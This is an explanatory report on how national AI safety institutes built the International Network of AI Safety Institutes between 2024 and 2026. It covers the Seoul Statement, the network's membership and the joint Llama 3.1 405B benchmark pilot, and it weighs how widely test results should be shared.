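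The four institutes took their name, their emphasis on evaluation and their preference for technical work over regulation from the UK. They did not copy the most expensive part of the UK institute, a large in-house team with early access to companies' models. There is no public sign that any of them tested an unreleased frontier model in 2024. Money was one obstacle. Another was that the leading developers were mostly American and had little reason to grant access to a small institute in another country.

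Even a small institute was useful to these governments as a counterpart to the British and American ones. Singapore and Canada had both agreed to work with the UK institute before they had their own.

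## How did agreements between pairs of countries become a network?

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union declared a shared ambition to develop an international network for AI safety science. Two of the signatories, the UK and the US, already had ties with five of the other nine: Canada, Japan, Singapore, France and the EU. France and the EU had no institute on the British model, so a French research body and a European regulator took on their side of the work.

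### France and the European Union

The UK institute's French partner was Inria, the national research institute for digital science. The two governments announced the partnership on 29 February 2024, a month before the UK–US memorandum, according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024). The partnership was meant to support "the safe and responsible development of AI technology", but the governments named no tests or timetable. The £800,000 of joint funding they announced the same day was for wider research efforts, such as bids to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. In May, Inria and France's national measurement laboratory began a programme to evaluate general-purpose models. France announced its own safety institute in 2025.

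In early April 2024, the US institute and the European AI Office committed to a dialogue, according to the White House's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The office enforces the EU's AI Act, so it has regulatory powers that the other institutes lack. CSIS expected the office's AI safety unit to employ about 50 people.

CSIS described the purpose of this dialogue as developing evaluation tools together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists other subjects for the opening session in Washington on 11 July: the watermarking of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. The US still had a commercial reason to stay close to the office, which had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for developers of the most powerful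 models, almost all of whom are American.

### The Seoul Statement beside the memorandum

The governments set out their ambition for a network in the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The table compares it with *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, the official summary of the UK–US memorandum.

| | UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | Seoul Statement, May 2024 |
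|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wording | The institutes "intend to" do what is listed | Steps "may include" what is listed |
| Compatible methods | An "interoperable" programme of work | "Complementarity and interoperability" of methods |
| Information | Sharing across all activities, within laws and contracts | Sharing of information about models, "as appropriate" |
| Evaluations | A shared approach, including infrastructure | Exchange or joint creation of evaluations and data sets |
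| Joint test | At least one, on a public model | None promised |
| Personnel exchanges | To be explored | None |
| Harms and incidents | Not in the summary | Monitoring |
| Other countries | Similar collaborations | A network "among key partners" |

The Seoul text kept compatible methods, information sharing and joint work on evaluations, but in weaker language. A government could do nothing on its list and still comply. The text dropped the promise of a joint test, and it dropped personnel exchanges even though the same governments had planned at Bletchley to explore secondments. This may be because some of them had no institute that could run a test or lend staff.

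The Seoul Statement is broader in other respects. The signatories wanted to use the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of AI risks, as a common basis for policy. They also listed shared technical resources and better research security among the possible steps.

### Did the agreements lead to the network?

CSIS called the network a "logical next step" after the bilateral agreements, and several official texts support this view. The April memorandum refers to future "linkages between countries on AI safety". The UK government had gone further in February, writing that the partnership with Inria brought France into a "growing global network" for safety testing, alongside the US and Singapore.

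On the day of the Seoul Statement, Raimondo announced that the US Commerce Department would help launch the network. According to the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the network would "strengthen and expand on" the US institute's existing collaborations with the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office.

In the UK–Canada statement, as ISED published it, both countries committed to "an international network to accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". The UK government dates the partnership to 20 May, one day before the Seoul Statement, which contains almost the same phrase. Officials probably had the Seoul draft when they wrote the Canadian text. If so, the phrase shows that the network was already under negotiation, but it is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

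There is also a good case against the claim. The eleven Seoul signatories are the same eleven governments that backed the Safety Testing statement at Bletchley, when the UK's partnerships with the US and Singapore were only hours old. In Seoul they acknowledged that statement by name but did not mention the memorandum or any other bilateral agreement. Much of what the Seoul text has in common with the memorandum, including shared testing methods, research collaboration and the sharing of results, also appears in the UK government's record of the Bletchley session. The idea of "interoperability" appears in the memorandum and the Seoul Statement but not in the Bletchley text. However, the word is so common in technology policy that this proves little.

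In May 2024, four of the signatories (Australia, Germany, Italy and South Korea) had no known agreement between institutes, and none of them had a working institute to make one. Australia and the UK did not publish their agreement until May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

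The rival explanation is that the network grew out of the summits. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) places the San Francisco meeting in a series that began at Bletchley, continued in Seoul and was due to resume in Paris in February 2025. The summits better explain who signed at Seoul, because four of the signatories had no bilateral agreement and so no obvious place in a network built from such agreements. The agreements had more influence on who did the work. The US, the UK and Singapore ran the network's first test, and all three already had ties with one another.

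### The founding ten

In September 2024, the US announced that it would host the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, to agree on priorities and begin technical cooperation, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) listed the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. This list added Kenya to the Seoul signatories and omitted Germany and Italy.

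*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that Germany and Italy still took part indirectly, through the EU. France, also an EU member, kept its own seat, perhaps because it was about to host the next summit or because it had its own evaluation programme.

Kenya fits neither explanation of the network well. It had not backed the Bletchley testing statement or the Seoul Statement, and it had no known agreement with another country's institute. According to CSIS, neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. The US gave no public reason for choosing Kenya. At Bletchley, however, the governments had hoped to help developing countries build testing capabilities, and without Kenya the network would have had no African member.

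China was absent, as it had been from the Bletchley testing statement. TIME reported that Senator Schumer, in a recorded address to the San Francisco meeting, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for AI. Adan and colleagues thought China was too important in frontier development to ignore, but expected the US and its allies to resist making it a full member. They suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres in a lesser role.

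### The Llama pilot

In October and November 2024, before the network first met, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words;
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text does not answer some of the questions, so that a model may be tempted to invent something;
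- MMMLU, a test of performance in fourteen languages.

The institutes acknowledged in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that the first two tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. That mattered little, because they wanted to learn how to run a test together. Technical staff met every week. Each team recorded its prompts and settings, such as how much randomness it allowed in the model's answers and the maximum answer length. They also tried two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to learn how to make them work together.

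On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

To find out why, the institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. A model that solves a problem correctly still gets no credit if the limit cuts it off before it gives its answer, or if the software looks for the number in the wrong place. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap larger than the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points combined. The UK apparently used different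 worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

The SQuAD2.0 results, by contrast, differed because the institutes had deliberately used different prompts to see how much they mattered. The US got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3 on F1, a score that combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The US had the model reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore added four examples.

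None of the scores is a mistake, so the institutes could close a gap like this only by agreeing on how hard an evaluator should try to get the best performance out of a model. The choice is harmless on a reading test, but when a test measures how much a model can help with cyberattacks, a less thorough evaluator could report the model as safer than it is.

Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Network members discussed the results and concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a follow-up exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, on how well models obey safety rules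 in different languages.

The pilot showed that institutes can run the same benchmark on the same model and still get scores that are not comparable. If the three had exchanged only their final figures, they might have mistaken Singapore's 89.9% for a finding about Llama. They caught the fault because they had repeated one another's measurement, which the UK and US did not do in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For future tests, the institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

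The remedy was unusually easy to apply here. Llama and the benchmarks were public, so the institutes could share transcripts without a developer's permission. But contracts and secrecy laws may protect the transcripts when the model is unreleased or the test is about dangerous pathogens.

### Pairs or the whole network?

The UK and US institutes can learn things about unreleased models that the other eight members cannot easily find out. One argument for keeping the most sensitive information within trusted pairs is that companies might give less access if they knew that test results would be shared more widely, as Adan and colleagues warned.

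Leaks are the other main worry. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that the damage could go beyond a company's trade secrets. Evaluators test whether a model can help with an attack by trying to draw that help out of it, so an attacker could learn to do the same from a detailed account of their methods. Even results shared without the methods might show a rival developer which lines of research are promising.

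Adan and colleagues suggested sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have secure systems. Canada and Australia could qualify along with the UK and the US, since all four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

One reason to share results across the network is that a model's risks can reach countries that haven't tested it. People in Kenya or Japan can use a model that only the British and American institutes have tested, and at Bletchley governments planned to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed. Sharing also saves small institutes from repeating work they barely have the resources to do. Thurnherr added that common methods would spare companies from facing different demands in each country and make it harder for a developer to move to wherever the standards are weakest.

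She proposed sorting information by risk. The UK and US would by default share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons on building an institute with the whole network. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model was released, the results of its pre-release tests. They would not share test results for unreleased models, access to those models or the models' underlying data with the whole network, though the two institutes might still share them with particular allies.

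This division is sensible for most of the material, but most members would not receive warnings before release. Warnings are most useful then, because the developer can still fix the problem and other governments can prepare. The objection about companies' trust also depends on testing being voluntary, and Thurnherr acknowledged that it would weaken if the institutes gained powers to demand information. Such powers would not remove the danger of leaks.

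She also saw a risk in avoiding all duplication, because several institutes should check important results. The Llama pilot bears her out on this.

In 2024 the most sensitive exchanges stayed between the UK and US institutes. The UK gave the US its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and there is no public sign that other institutes received them. By July 2026, Canada's institute was proposing wider sharing. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators not publish methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, but suggests they could send them securely to trusted bodies, including the network's members. These recommendations are for evaluators in general and don't oblige any institute to share anything.

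### The launch in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US as its first chair. The ten members had agreed on a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Under testing, they planned to develop common best practices, and their work "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations. The statement qualifies all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Like the Seoul Statement, on which it builds, it does not mention the bilateral agreements.

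The members also agreed that risk assessments of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery. That total seems to include only one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million contribution.

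The US set up a separate taskforce of its own agencies, led by the US institute, for national security testing in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber risks. The network's members had yet to settle its structure and how often it would meet. Adan and colleagues had described it shortly before as more a gathering of institutes than an organisation.

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
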